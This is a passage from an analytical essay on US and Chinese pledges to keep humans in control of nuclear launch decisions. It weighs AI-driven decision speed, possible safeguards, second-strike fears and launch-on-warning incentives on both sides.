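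A second reply is that the promise was only a beginning. Scharre and Depp call the 2024 agreement "a valuable first step" and say much work remains. The first of five principles Lin (2025) lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is meaningful human control in nuclear decision-making *processes*, which is broader than control over the final order. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) recommends cooperative security agreements to turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

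A safeguard that answered the Chinese complaint would have to address the time available for a decision or the evidence behind it. For example, the two governments could declare that they would not launch on the output of a single fused system, or that an officer would always examine raw data from two kinds of sensor before an alert went to the leadership. Outsiders could not verify either declaration, and a president might ignore it in an emergency. Still, officers train according to declared procedures, and a force that had practised waiting for radar data would find it harder to act in 90 seconds.

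The Federation of American Scientists comes closer than most to accepting the Chinese concern. It lists "eroding assured second‑strike capability" among the hazards that the Pentagon should manage when it brings AI into nuclear command, along with software faults and people's tendency to trust machines too much. American officials have not promised to limit AI to protect China's second strike, and it is hard to imagine that they would, since some of them see the ability to hit Chinese missiles as part of deterrence.

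### The same test for China

The whole Chinese objection to the Lima sentence also applies to China, which agreed to the same sentence. China is in a weaker position to object, because it has never matched the American commitment about *informing* the decision. A Chinese author who thinks that wider American promise is inadequate can't consistently regard the narrower Lima promise as enough.

As China moves towards launching on warning, it has more reason to want speed and, the Jamestown Foundation argues, to let AI process the data behind a nuclear decision. An American analyst could combine the Pentagon's figures for Chinese satellites with optimistic assumptions about software and write that China was about to cut its decision time to a few minutes. The evidence for that would be about as good as the evidence for the 90-second claim.

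The PLA's general assurances about AI are also in doubt. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) writes that *PLA Daily* has for years promised that AI can't replace commanders, a promise it may no longer be able to keep. That promise is about commanders in general, and a leadership that distrusts its generals might be glad to replace some of their judgment with AI while protecting its own authority over nuclear weapons. Noude reports that Xi chaired a meeting on the military uses of AI in July 2026.

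Some differences between the two countries support the Chinese authors' argument. By Stanciuc's account, the United States has around 1,800 deployed warheads, nearly three times China's whole stockpile, and many of them are on submarines. Faster Chinese decisions would therefore threaten American retaliation much less than faster American decisions would threaten Chinese retaliation. And as long as China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles, the speed of its software hardly matters, because fetching a warhead takes far longer than any briefing.

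These differences bear only on the fear of a disarming strike, not on the danger of a mistaken launch, for which one missile is enough. Americans also fear a disarming strike. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors threaten the survival of US missile submarines, and suggested looking at road-mobile missiles as a supplement. Its reasoning and proposed remedy are much the same as those from Shanghai.

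Some Chinese researchers write about errors in a way that could also apply to China. In 2026, two military institutes published an analysis of the risk that AI will amplify false data, and Sun told Buckley that Beijing gives such risks great weight. But the review contains no official Chinese statement. Noude writes that no official talks have followed up on the 2024 pledge, although the two governments have since agreed to discuss AI more generally.

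Buckley's article suggests that fear of American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. That fear could also change how China operates its existing arsenal. Chinese leaders who believed that Washington might decide in 90 seconds would have a reason to keep more warheads on missiles and prepare to launch on warning. They would then need fast software of their own to judge whether the warning was real.
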